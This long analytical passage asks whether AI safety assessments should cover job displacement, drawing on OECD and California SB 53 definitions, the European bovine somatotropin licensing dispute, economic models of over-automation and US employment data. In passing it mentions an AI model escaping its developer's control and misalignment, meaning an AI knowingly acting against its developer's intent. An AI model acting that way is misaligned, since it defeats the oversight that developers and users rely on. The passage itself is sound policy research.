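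The loss of 800,000 clerks' jobs could qualify as an incident under several of these headings. It would cause financial harm and indirectly damage people's health, and it might harm communities that depended on the work. The dismissals took two years, but they could still count as one incident because an incident can be a series of events. Perset and Aranda also define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Job losses large enough to strain institutions come close to that definition.

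Only the heading on rights distinguishes harming people from wronging them. It includes breaches of laws that protect labour rights. If a company used AI to dismiss people illegally, that would count as an incident under this heading, but lawful redundancies would not.

A definition this wide also covers much else. If the new baker used AI to set his prices, the older baker's losses would be an indirect financial harm and so, on a literal reading, an AI incident. This matters little for the OECD's purpose. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on the definitions, describes a monitor that collects incidents from public sources, partly to help identify AI applications that may need regulators' attention. An entry in the monitor does not oblige anyone to withdraw a product. But the definition would be unworkable as a condition for releasing a model, because almost any useful model causes someone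 a financial loss.

California's definition is far narrower. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to assess their models for "catastrophic risk" and publish how they manage it. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists the thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. These are much like the thresholds in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

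California's legislators took a position close to Mill's. Their list of crimes covers force and fraud, including theft by false pretences, but leaves out competition. Displacement is not on the list either, and a human who does a clerk's work more cheaply also commits no crime.

The act's wording on property damage is narrower than that of an earlier version of the bill, which covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis has the phrase that became law. The act still counts intangible property, which might seem to include purely financial losses, but it provides that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. If a new model made a company's business obsolete and wiped out $5 billion of its market value, the shareholders' loss would therefore not count. It would be odd for the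 same law to count the wages that the company's staff lost to the same competition.

California's act gives workers a role in its provisions on public investment, but its provisions on risk do not cover harm to their jobs. The act provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and gives three of the consortium's 14 seats to labour organisations that represent affected workers.

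These definitions were drafted for different purposes, so none should be treated as the true meaning of harm. A definition can be broad if it only helps governments track what AI does, but one that determines what a company must do before selling a product needs to exclude losses that society wants the company to be free to cause.

### The view that AI safety covers any harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the objection's first premise. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They explicitly include economic harms, along with bias, surveillance and large-scale terrorism.

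They accept that not everyone in the field uses the term this way, since many researchers reserve it for catastrophic risks from future systems and others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They think a good one should explain what the field's recognised research has in common and help reduce the harm AI causes.

Their reply to the engineering view applies directly to the use of Guide 51. If only engineering methods counted, AI safety would exclude philosophical arguments that a powerful AI might seek resources at people's expense, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. Few people in the field would accept that. If AI safety already includes work that no product standard covers, a definition written for product standards cannot set its limits.

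Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the boundary of safety research influences which research gets priority, who counts as an expert and whose concerns politicians hear about. If work on economic harm counts as safety research, the people who do it are more likely to be included when governments discuss AI safety.

But their view does not show that losing work to a machine is a harm of the relevant kind. They observe that AI safety researchers largely take for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone could measure it. Challenges to those assumptions, they add, often belong elsewhere. They also place many questions about justice and the legitimacy of power outside AI safety, because those questions are not mainly about reducing harm. Someone who thinks the main problem with automation is an unfair division of the gains could accept their definition and still conclude that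 most of the problem lies outside AI safety.

Their definition also describes a field of research, which can be much broader than the tests for a product. Medical researchers study poverty because it makes people ill, but regulators do not consider whether a new drug will increase poverty when they decide whether to approve it. Similarly, economic disruption could be a proper subject for AI safety research without being a reason to withhold a model.

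The objection therefore applies to gating a model on lost earnings, but not to listing or reporting economic disruption. It is weaker against gating on deaths, because deaths are injuries on any definition. A defender of the objection needs other arguments in that case, such as that a developer is badly placed to prevent the deaths.

### The dispute over a fourth hurdle

Governments have already had to decide what to do about a product that seemed safe but threatened people's livelihoods. Bovine somatotropin, or BST, is a hormone that cows produce naturally and that directs more of their food into making milk. By the late 1980s companies could make it by genetic engineering, and farmers could inject it into cows to raise their yields.

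British and European regulators assessed veterinary medicines for safety, quality and efficacy. A minister explained to the British Parliament that safety covered both the treated animals and the people who drank their milk (Hansard, 1997). Some politicians and farming representatives wanted to add a fourth criterion, the product's social and economic effects, which became known as the "fourth hurdle".

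The fear for farmers' livelihoods was reasonable. The European Community had introduced milk quotas in 1984, so if each cow gave more milk, farmers as a whole could not simply sell more. They would need fewer cows, and some farmers would probably go out of business. Similarly, a copywriting agency whose orders stay at 1,000 a month needs half as many copywriters if each one's output doubles.

In a House of Commons debate in November 1989, David Curry, a junior agriculture minister, agreed that the effects on dairy farming and the rural economy were important. But he argued that a fourth criterion would need an objective standard like those for the other three, and that as far as he knew nobody had managed to formulate one (Hansard, 1989). Forecasts of the economic effects rested on guesses about how many farmers would use BST and how much they would gain from it.

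Curry also pointed out that milk yields per cow in the United Kingdom had risen by 27% between 1970 and 1988 without BST, enough to produce the same amount of milk with about 21% fewer cows. If farmers had to live with this effect when it came from better breeding and feed, it is hard to see why a medicines regulator should protect them from it when it came from an injection. Curry wanted agricultural policy to deal with the economic questions. He said companies would stop investing in new products unless they knew they could sell the ones that were safe.

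Ron Davies, a Labour MP, thought this separation was a pretence. He predicted that the European Community would refuse BST whatever the scientists concluded, and noted that Curry's predecessor had already agreed with other European ministers that BST's future was "a political issue". Davies also cited Lord Plumb, a former president of the National Farmers' Union, who expected a fourth hurdle to become part of licensing and wanted vets to keep it as close to scientific evidence as possible.

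Davies's prediction was largely right. The Community imposed a moratorium on BST in 1990. In April 1991 the Commission was still examining the socio-economic implications, according to Hansard (1991), and no member state could license the hormone before 1992. The Council of Ministers then extended the ban to the end of 1993. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that the Council based its decision on a Commission report about the economic effects. The Commission warned that extra milk might not fit with the Community's agricultural policy and that consumers might buy less milk if they distrusted the hormone.

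The industry objected strongly. One critic quoted in BioWorld warned that a proposed ban on the hormone would be "the first ever based solely on socioeconomic reasoning". Supporters of the ban had argued mainly that the hormone threatened small family farms. Tom McDermott of Monsanto, the American company that made one version of the hormone, said the ban would make European regulation less consistent and drive investment abroad.

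The European Union's veterinary medicines committee approved Monsanto's product in 1993, as BioWorld reported, but the agriculture ministers kept it off the market by extending the moratorium to the end of 1999. The United Kingdom voted against the extension because it saw no scientific justification for it (Hansard, 1995). By early 1996 the Commission had accepted that milk from treated cows posed no risk to people, according to a British minister (Hansard, 1996).

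The United States decided differently. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates veterinary drugs, approved Monsanto's product in November 1993 after reviewing its safety and efficacy, including the safety of the milk, according to FDA (1999). The agency did not weigh the likely effect on small dairy farms. Opposition from small farmers in Wisconsin led to a 90-day moratorium on sales, according to the Mandala Projects, and sales began in February 1994.

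Van Berkum, Bijman and colleagues (1996), in *The Future of Bovine Somatotropin in the European Union*, expected public attitudes and the socio-economic effects on dairy farming to be the decisive issues for BST in Europe. The official case against it instead rested on new evidence about the cows' health. In March 1999 the EU's scientific committee on animal welfare concluded that farmers should not use BST because it substantially increased foot problems, udder infections and reactions at the injection site, according to CORDIS's *Committee votes for ban on BST*. Two years earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that expert committees in Britain and Europe had found no hazard to animal health or welfare.

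The Council of the European Union then imposed a ban with no end date in its *Council Decision of 17 December 1999 concerning the placing on the market* (1999). The Commission's reasons for proposing it, which appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(1999)544* (1999), concern the health and welfare of the cows, not farmers' incomes.

They also do not rely on a danger to people, though a second EU committee had warned of a potential risk to public health, according to CORDIS's *BST-usage causes public health concern*. The FDA said part of that committee's reasoning was inconsistent with current science. An international expert committee had earlier found that residues of the hormone were not a dietary hazard, according to the International Programme on Chemical Safety.

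This history gives considerable support to critics of making AI approval depend on job effects. Economic effects gave ministers a reason to keep postponing a decision on BST, but never a standard it could pass or fail. Monsanto could run a trial to measure udder infections, but not one to show that small farms would survive. The EU finally settled the matter on animal welfare grounds, which the ordinary safety criterion already covered. An AI developer facing a test for economic disruption could likewise have no experiment that would show its model was acceptable.

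Advocates can reply that governments did withhold a product for years, in large part because of what it might do to people's livelihoods, so lost livelihoods can be a reason to keep a product off the market. Scientific committees assessed the hormone, the Commission reported on the economics, and ministers decided, so vets did not have to judge the future of family farms. Under a similar arrangement for AI, safety assessors would test for dangerous capabilities, someone else would report on jobs, and only elected governments could delay a model on economic grounds.

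The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences favour both sides. Europe gave up little by delaying BST, because its quotas already prevented farmers from selling much more milk. Withholding a model that helps people in hundreds of occupations would mean giving up far more. But BST threatened only some of the farmers in a single industry, and most Western European governments still thought protecting their livelihoods justified a moratorium.

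## Whether displacement only moves income or also wastes it

BST threatened to put some dairy farmers out of business, but it would also have let others gain by producing the same milk from fewer cows. Similarly, when a machine takes over a worker's task, she loses income, but her employer or its customers save money, and the country as a whole may be no poorer. A distributional effect is a change in who gains and who loses, rather than in the total. The objection from economics is that displacement is a distributional effect, and so should be handled through taxes and benefits, not safety testing.

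The objection has three premises. The first is that AI hurts displaced workers only through wages and prices. The second is that such effects do not make an economy less efficient if its markets are competitive and complete, meaning people can buy and sell everything they care about, including insurance against future misfortunes. The third is that governments help the losers best through taxes and transfers, because then nobody has to give up what the technology produces. Most of the economic research concerns the second premise, and several models of automation show how it can fail.

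### Why gains and losses can cancel out

*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) distinguishes pecuniary externalities, which work only through prices or wages, from technological ones, in which one person's action affects another directly. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is a technological externality. If the factory's workers move into town and push up rents, the effect on other tenants is pecuniary.

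The difference matters because a lower price hurts the seller but helps the buyer. Suppose AI takes over enough bookkeeping that the going rate for human bookkeepers falls from $40 an hour to $35. For each hour they still work, the bookkeeper loses $5 and the client saves $5. Some bookkeepers will leave the trade because they have something better to do than work for $35 an hour, so they lose less than $5 an hour. When the price change is small, their losses are negligible. With the smoke, nobody gains what the neighbours lose.

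Greenwald and Stiglitz say this result requires everyone to face prices that "correctly reflect opportunity costs". The opportunity cost of an hour's work is what that hour would be worth in its best alternative use.

When a change is too large for its gains and losses to cancel out neatly, economists often apply the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The test always subtracts gains from losses, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves open whether to do so.

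### One task, two outcomes

Suppose a firm pays $100 in wages for a task that a machine can do for $60. The worker's next best job would pay her $70, which is what her time is worth there. If the firm automates, it gains $40 and she loses $30, so society gains $10. The firm could pay her the $30 and keep the rest, so the change passes the compensation test.

Now suppose her time is worth only $50 in the next best job. The firm still gains $40, but she loses $50, so society loses $10. Even if the firm gave her everything it saved, she would be worse off. It automates anyway because the machine costs $60 and her wage is $100, and it ignores the $50 her time is worth elsewhere.

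The failed assumption is that the wage is a good enough guide to what the worker's time is worth elsewhere. Her wage is higher than that value in both versions, whereas in a perfectly competitive market she could find another job at close to $100 and would lose almost nothing. In the first version, the firm still makes the right choice, because her wage and the value of her time elsewhere are both above the cost of the machine. In the second, the machine costs less than her wage but more than her time is worth elsewhere, so the firm makes the wrong choice.

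A flexible wage would prevent the mistake. A worker whose time is worth $50 elsewhere could offer to do the task for $55. The firm would save $45 instead of $40, so it would not buy the machine, and she would be $5 better off than in the other job. A worker with a $70 alternative would not accept less than $70, so the firm would rightly still automate.

The compensation test is limited because it counts a dollar the same whether it goes to a shareholder or a dismissed clerk, and because it leaves out harm to health unless someone puts a price on it. If losing her job also did $15 of damage to the first worker's health, society's gain of $10 would become a loss of $5. Given the evidence on illness and early death after job loss, anyone who applies the test to displacement should include these harms.

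### Wages above what the work is worth elsewhere

Whether the second version is common enough to matter is an empirical question. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation tends to hit the jobs with the largest rents. A rent is the gap between a worker's wage and what she could earn elsewhere. Suppose two workers could each earn $50 elsewhere, but one is paid $55 and the other $100. A firm with access to a $60 machine will replace only the second. The firm saves her whole wage, including the $50 rent, but that rent was only a payment from the firm to her and not a cost to society.

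Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of waste offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. That is hard to reconcile with the view that automation only moves income around. By their estimate, at least a tenth of the gains remained, so automation still made the country richer, though by much less than firms saved.

They also attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers to automation, but only a fifth of that 52% to lost rents. Much of the remaining effect may have been ordinary redistribution. The estimates cover a period before firms used language models, so they show that automation can waste a lot of income but don't establish that AI will do so.

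Taxes can create a similar gap. Suppose $25 of the firm's $100 goes to the government as tax on the worker's pay. If the machine replaces her and she leaves paid work for unpaid work at home that is worth $50 to her, the firm gains $40, she loses $25 and the government loses $25. Society again loses $10, this time because the tax made her labor cost the firm more than it cost society.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American tax system encourages too much automation by taxing labour too heavily and capital too lightly. They find that the last tasks firms automate raise productivity little but still displace workers. They estimate that if the best possible tax system is out of reach, more modest reforms could raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and that a tax on automation would also help.

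But Acemoglu and colleagues find that if governments taxed capital and labour at the right rates, firms would automate the right amount without any further correction. They assume that other labour market problems affect all tasks equally. On this account, the market failure is real, and the way to fix it is to change the tax code.

### Workers who can neither borrow nor insure themselves

Greenwald and Stiglitz attack the second premise much more generally. By their test, an economy is wasting something if a government could introduce a small tax or subsidy, pay every household just enough to keep it as well off as before, and still have money left over.

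Greenwald and Stiglitz show that some tax or subsidy can leave money over to make everyone better off, unless its effect on firms' profits exactly equals its effect on the money households need to stay as well off as before. They count only effects that do not come through prices, such as a change in the average ability of job applicants when employers can't tell good applicants from bad. The result holds wherever information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, which they consider true of practically all economies.

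The second premise is therefore false as a description of any real economy. The trouble for advocates of assessing jobs is that the result applies to nearly every market, including the one in which the new baker ruins the old one. It also doesn't say in which direction the mistake runs. If AI led firms to close whole departments, many able people would start looking for work, and the average applicant would improve. Other employers would benefit, and the firms that automated would ignore that benefit. Through this channel alone, there would be too little automation. (Greenwald and Stiglitz also set aside whether real politicians would pass the taxes they describe.)

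Anyone who wants to restrict automation on these grounds has to say which market is missing and why its absence leads to too much automation. One candidate is insurance. A 30-year-old paralegal can insure her house against fire, but she can't buy a policy that pays out if software makes her occupation obsolete. Economists call a contract that pays out only if a stated event occurs a contingent claim. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) linked the lack of such contracts to pecuniary externalities.

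In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model this gap. Firms can automate one of two occupations. Workers in the automated occupation can move to the other only when an opportunity comes up. They may spend time unemployed or retraining during the move, and they are permanently less productive afterwards because some of their skills don't transfer. They have no insurance against automation and can borrow only a limited amount.

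Displaced workers expect to earn more once they have moved to new jobs, so they want to borrow against their future pay, but many soon reach their borrowing limit. A dollar today is then worth much more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms still use the market rate to decide how fast to automate, so they automate too fast.

For example, suppose automating now instead of later costs a worker $1,000 this year and brings her $1,100 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, the later sum is worth about $1,048 today, so the change is worthwhile for her if she can borrow. But if she can't borrow and is already behind on her rent, she may reasonably prefer the $1,000 now.

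Beraja and Zorzi show that a tax on automation, combined with policies that influence how workers move between jobs, could make displaced workers better off without making others worse off. A government would have reason to introduce the tax even if it cared nothing about equality. This reason for the tax disappears in the long run, once workers have moved.

When Beraja and Zorzi fit a richer version of the model to the American economy, the best tax lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It raises the welfare of automated workers by the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, but lowers that of other workers by 0.19% and of new generations by 0.08%. Overall, welfare rises by 0.20%.

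That is a small gain, and the estimate is sensitive to the model's design. In a June 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi had put the gain at about 4%, twenty times as much. The finding that there is a gain has held up better than the estimate of its size. If AI displaces workers much faster than earlier technologies did, more of them might hit their borrowing limits at once, but the published figures are based on wage changes since 1980, so we can't tell from them whether that would happen.

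### Lost wages and lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that when firms replace workers with AI, they destroy demand that other firms depend on, because displaced workers are also customers. They argue that firms would do this even if every manager foresaw the loss of demand.

Suppose seven identical firms compete in an industry, and each pays $100 in wages for a task that AI can do for $60. A displaced worker recovers 30% of her wage from a new job or from benefits, so she loses $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry $35 in sales. The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only $5 in sales and its six rivals lose the other $30. In deciding whether to automate, a firm therefore weighs its $40 saving against its own $5 loss rather than the industry's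 $35 loss.

In the model, each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. If the extra cost rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks automated, a firm acting alone will continue until this cost reaches $35, at 35% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales and stop at 5%. In general, the difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where ℓ is the demand lost per task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate.

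The formula implies that the gap widens as the number of firms grows, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. This is odd, since competition normally helps consumers. A monopolist would bear all the damage, so it would automate exactly as much as is good for the industry.

If AI were equally easy to use for every task and displaced workers recovered nothing, the lost demand would be $50 per task, more than the $40 saved. Each firm would still automate every task whatever its rivals did, because it would save $40 per task and bear only about $7 of the loss. Once all seven had done so, each would be $10 per task worse off than if none had. They could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that too much automation harms owners as well as workers, so it isn't a transfer from workers to owners.

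This conclusion depends heavily on what happens to the money firms save. In the basic version, owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spent half their profits there, as workers do with their wages, each firm in the example would automate 31% of its tasks instead of 35%. The gap would disappear only if owners spent nearly all their profits in the industry.

However, owners can spend the money in other industries, which then gain customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that looking at one industry understates the problem, because dismissed workers buy less from every industry, but looking at one industry also leaves out what owners spend in the others. Demand in the whole economy falls only if owners spend much less of the money than workers would have, and neither new investment nor government spending makes up the difference.

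A defender of the objection can also question whether the loss is real. In the basic version of the model, firms produce the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so a fall in demand only lowers the price. The firms lose revenue, but buyers outside the industry get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in dollars, which leaves out that benefit. They acknowledge a related problem with more productive AI, where their measure understates the gain to consumers. Part of what they count as waste may therefore be another pecuniary effect. It is still a real loss when people who want to work sit idle, but it is the same loss as in the example of the single task.

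Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a crisis. They say the effect would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that this would take faster and larger displacement than has occurred so far. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little.

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, considers how lost demand could build up over time. Firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, profit margins shrink, and other firms turn to AI to cut their own costs. New kinds of work counteract this. Chen describes three possible outcomes: new work may appear fast enough to maintain labour's share of national income, that share may settle at a lower level, or it may collapse towards zero unless the government steps in.

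The third outcome would be a disaster by any standard, but Chen's argument for it is incomplete. He claims that displacement becomes explosive when AI improves too quickly, but in the equation he gives as support, faster displacement makes labour's share more stable, not less. Until someone resolves this contradiction, it's safer to treat the collapse as a hypothesis than as a result.

Chen calls the paper "a stress test, not a forecast". He asks how a shock to well-paid office workers would affect the financial system, because the top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47% to 65% of consumer spending, and lenders have assumed that their incomes are stable. Central banks already run stress tests to check whether banks could survive a bad scenario, not to decide whether a particular product should go on sale.

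### Which remedy follows

These models show that displacement can waste income as well as move it, and the study of rents suggests that it has done so on a large scale. Economists would treat all of these market failures with taxes, insurance or slower adoption.

Economists have also studied robot taxes on the older ground of fairness. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) work out how a government should tax new technology when its other means of redistribution are limited. The best tax on robots in their analysis is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. They also find that the best tax may fall rather than rise as automation spreads and inequality grows.

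Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, reach a similar conclusion about timing. They find that cheaper automation could cause a massive rise in inequality under the current American tax system. They would tax robots while today's routine workers are still in the labour force, because those workers are too far into their careers to switch occupations. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, since younger people can choose their occupations with automation in mind.

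Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies for the loss of demand. In their model, neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits changes how much firms automate. The basic income goes equally to people with and without jobs, so a dismissal reduces demand for the industry's products by as much as before. The tax takes the same share of a firm's profits whatever it decides. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firms help somewhat. Firms do not keep voluntary agreements. Only a tax on each automated task removes the problem. In the example of the seven firms, this tax would be $30, the part of the loss that falls on rivals.

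These remedies all work differently from a safety test. A developer decides once whether to release a model, and that decision covers every customer and use. A tax can vary by occupation and country, and it can fall over time, as nearly all these researchers recommend. It also still allows the most valuable uses. A 7% tax would raise the price of a $60 machine to about $64, so a firm that expected to save $3 would keep its worker, while one that expected to save $40 would still automate. If the developer withheld the machine, neither firm could automate, and a hospital couldn't use it for work that nobody was available to do.

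A flat tax would also get some cases wrong. It wouldn't stop the firm in the earlier example from wasting $10, because that firm also saves $40. To get every case right, the government would have to set the tax for each worker at the gap between her wage and the value of her time elsewhere. No government knows that figure for every worker, but a developer testing a model before release knows even less.

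Taxing a technology is also different from doing without it. Costinot and Werning find that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only limited ways to share the gains. This counts against withholding a model for the sake of equality. But it supports the objection less than it seems to, because Beraja and Zorzi point out that such studies assume workers either move freely between jobs or don't move at all. When workers move slowly and have trouble borrowing, they find that slowing automation can be worthwhile even apart from any effect on equality.

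Advocates of assessing jobs can also dispute the third premise. The compensation test requires only that the winners could pay the losers, and the lasting fall in displaced workers' earnings shows that in practice they often don't. Transfers also aren't always the cheapest remedy. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the American government would have to give the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 to help her as much as their tax would. The total would far exceed what the government now budgets for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

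If governments will neither tax automation nor compensate the people it harms, delaying a powerful model might be better than doing nothing. But someone would have to impose the delay. A legislature that refused to pay for wage insurance seems no more likely to agree to forgo a useful product. A developer could act without waiting for legislation, but it would then be deciding on its own how a country should divide its income. Unless its competitors also delayed, customers could automate with their models instead.

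A market failure would justify a safety test only if releasing a particular AI model would itself set off serious economic disruption, and if taxes and benefits could not respond in time. An event like Chen's third outcome might meet both conditions, which is a good reason to find out whether it can happen. None of the other economic models comes close to meeting them. Beraja and Zorzi's transition takes decades, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax that shrinks as displaced workers find new jobs.

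The objection therefore applies to gating, but not to listing or reporting. People who raise it should still want some reporting, because the remedies they prefer depend on it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax on automation requires the authorities to observe how much each firm automates, and they suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and compulsory disclosure. Chen warns that the first sign of trouble may be jobs that firms never advertise, which are harder to count than layoffs. Developers' data on how customers use their models could help with both problems.

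## Whether the risk lies in the model or in the economy around it

The next objection is that a safety assessment is the wrong place to look for job losses. It examines a model, usually before most customers have used it. It does not deal with the employer, who pays any tax on automation when replacing a worker, or with the government, which provides the worker's benefits.

The objection assumes that a safety assessment can measure only what a model can do, while job losses depend mostly on other things, such as how many new customers a lower price attracts, what employers do with the money they save, and what rival developers sell. It also assumes that these other things would lead to much the same result if one developer withheld its model. If these assumptions hold, a developer could not learn from its tests whether a model will displace workers, and could do little about it anyway.

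### Harms that no single developer could prevent

A structural risk arises from the interaction of many actors, and no single actor or system could have prevented it by behaving differently. The idea owes most to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, writers on AI policy mostly divided the dangers into misuse, where a person does harm with AI, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out harms that occur when AI systems work as intended and nobody misuses them.

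Their main example is Europe's railway system before 1914. Its schedules interlocked so tightly that armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the war's origins, this helped push governments that were acting defensively into fighting, though historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. In such cases, they argue, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the risk. With an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

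They include labour displacement among their examples because AI may make it increasingly attractive for firms to replace workers with machines. Suppose five developers sell models that write equally good product descriptions, and the copywriting agency is about to replace five copywriters with one of these models. If that model's developer withdraws it, the agency can subscribe to another the same week and dismiss the copywriters anyway. The copywriters keep their jobs only if all five developers withhold their models.

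Whether displacement is structural therefore depends on the market as well as on the harm. If one developer were two years ahead of the others, it alone could prevent this kind of automation for that long. A lead of a few months would matter much less, since many firms take longer than that to reorganise their work.

Google DeepMind has used the idea to limit the scope of its safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It identifies four sources of risk: misuse, misalignment (in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two.

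Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because each one often needs its own approach, and because these risks are much harder for a developer to address. Solutions often require new norms or institutions, and what counts as a solution may have to be settled politically. They also think the causes of these risks build up slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them.

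Most of these reasons concern who should do the work. They don't imply that structural risks are minor, and Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe, call the problems serious. Shah and colleagues mention growing inequality and the sense of achievement that people may lose as AI does more of their work, but they don't list job loss as an example, although it fits their definition.

The claim that there is plenty of time also fits badly with their view that AI will plausibly automate research and development, including research on AI. They expect that progress could then accelerate until people have very little time to notice problems and react. A harm that now takes decades might then take only a few years.

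Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more broadly against looking for risks in models. They write mainly about misuse and do not discuss jobs. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They conclude that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, with a few exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful in any setting.

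A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This is a fair correction, but it gives little support to assessing effects on jobs, because a product description is harmless in itself and reads the same whether the agency that ordered it is dismissing copywriters or hiring them.

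### How one capability can raise or lower employment

Suppose a model doubles each copywriter's output and the agency halves its price. How many more descriptions customers order depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly orders respond to price. If the elasticity is e, halving the price multiplies orders by 2^e. Each description now takes half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^e ÷ 2, or 2^(e − 1).

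For an agency that starts with ten copywriters and 1,000 orders a month, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of demand (e) | Orders a month | Copywriters needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | −50% |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7.1 | −29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 | none |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14.1 | +41% |

The model's score on a benchmark of work tasks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, would be the same in every row. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also lists the elasticity of demand as a factor in whether higher productivity raises or lowers employment.

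The calculation assumes that wages are the agency's only significant cost and do not change, that the AI costs almost nothing, and that the agency passes on everything it saves. The last assumption is especially important. If the agency passes on only half the saving, its price falls by 25% instead of 50%. At an elasticity of 1.5, orders then rise by 54%, which is not enough to keep everyone busy, so employment falls by 23%. The copywriters' jobs may therefore depend on how hard the agency has to compete with other agencies, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

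The formula also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price. The elasticity probably falls as the price falls, because once every product has a description, cutting the price further brings few new orders. An occupation could therefore grow in the first years of automation and shrink later.

A more serious limitation is that the formula applies only while each description still takes some human time. At an elasticity of 1.5, a model that made copywriters ten times as productive would more than triple their number, but a model that needed no copywriter would reduce it to zero, however many descriptions customers ordered. Once a model can do the whole job by itself, it is no longer uncertain whether employment will rise or fall, at least within one occupation. The objection therefore weakens as models improve, and developers have a reason to test whether a model can finish a job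 unaided, as well as how much it speeds people up.

### What the employment data can attribute to AI

In theory, AI could raise or lower employment. Economists who have studied employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 disagree about how much of the change is due to AI.

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The researchers rank occupations by how easily a language model could automate their tasks, divide them into five groups, and compare employment across the groups since November 2022.

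They find no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so the harm falls mainly on people who were never hired.

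Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. When they compare only the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment growth differs by 17.9 percentage points. After they adjust for interest rates, remote work and the share of workers with a degree, the difference shrinks to 8 points and is no longer statistically significant. The adjustment for education accounts for most of the reduction. Occupations that employ many graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect them because it is good at what colleges teach, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The exposed occupations were also following a different trend before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

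Using Anthropic's published data on how people use its Claude models, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. It did not fall in the same way where people use Claude to support their own work. This makes AI a more likely cause of the decline, but it also supports the objection. If AI is the cause, its effect depends on how people choose to use models, and the same model may reduce employment in one occupation but not in another.

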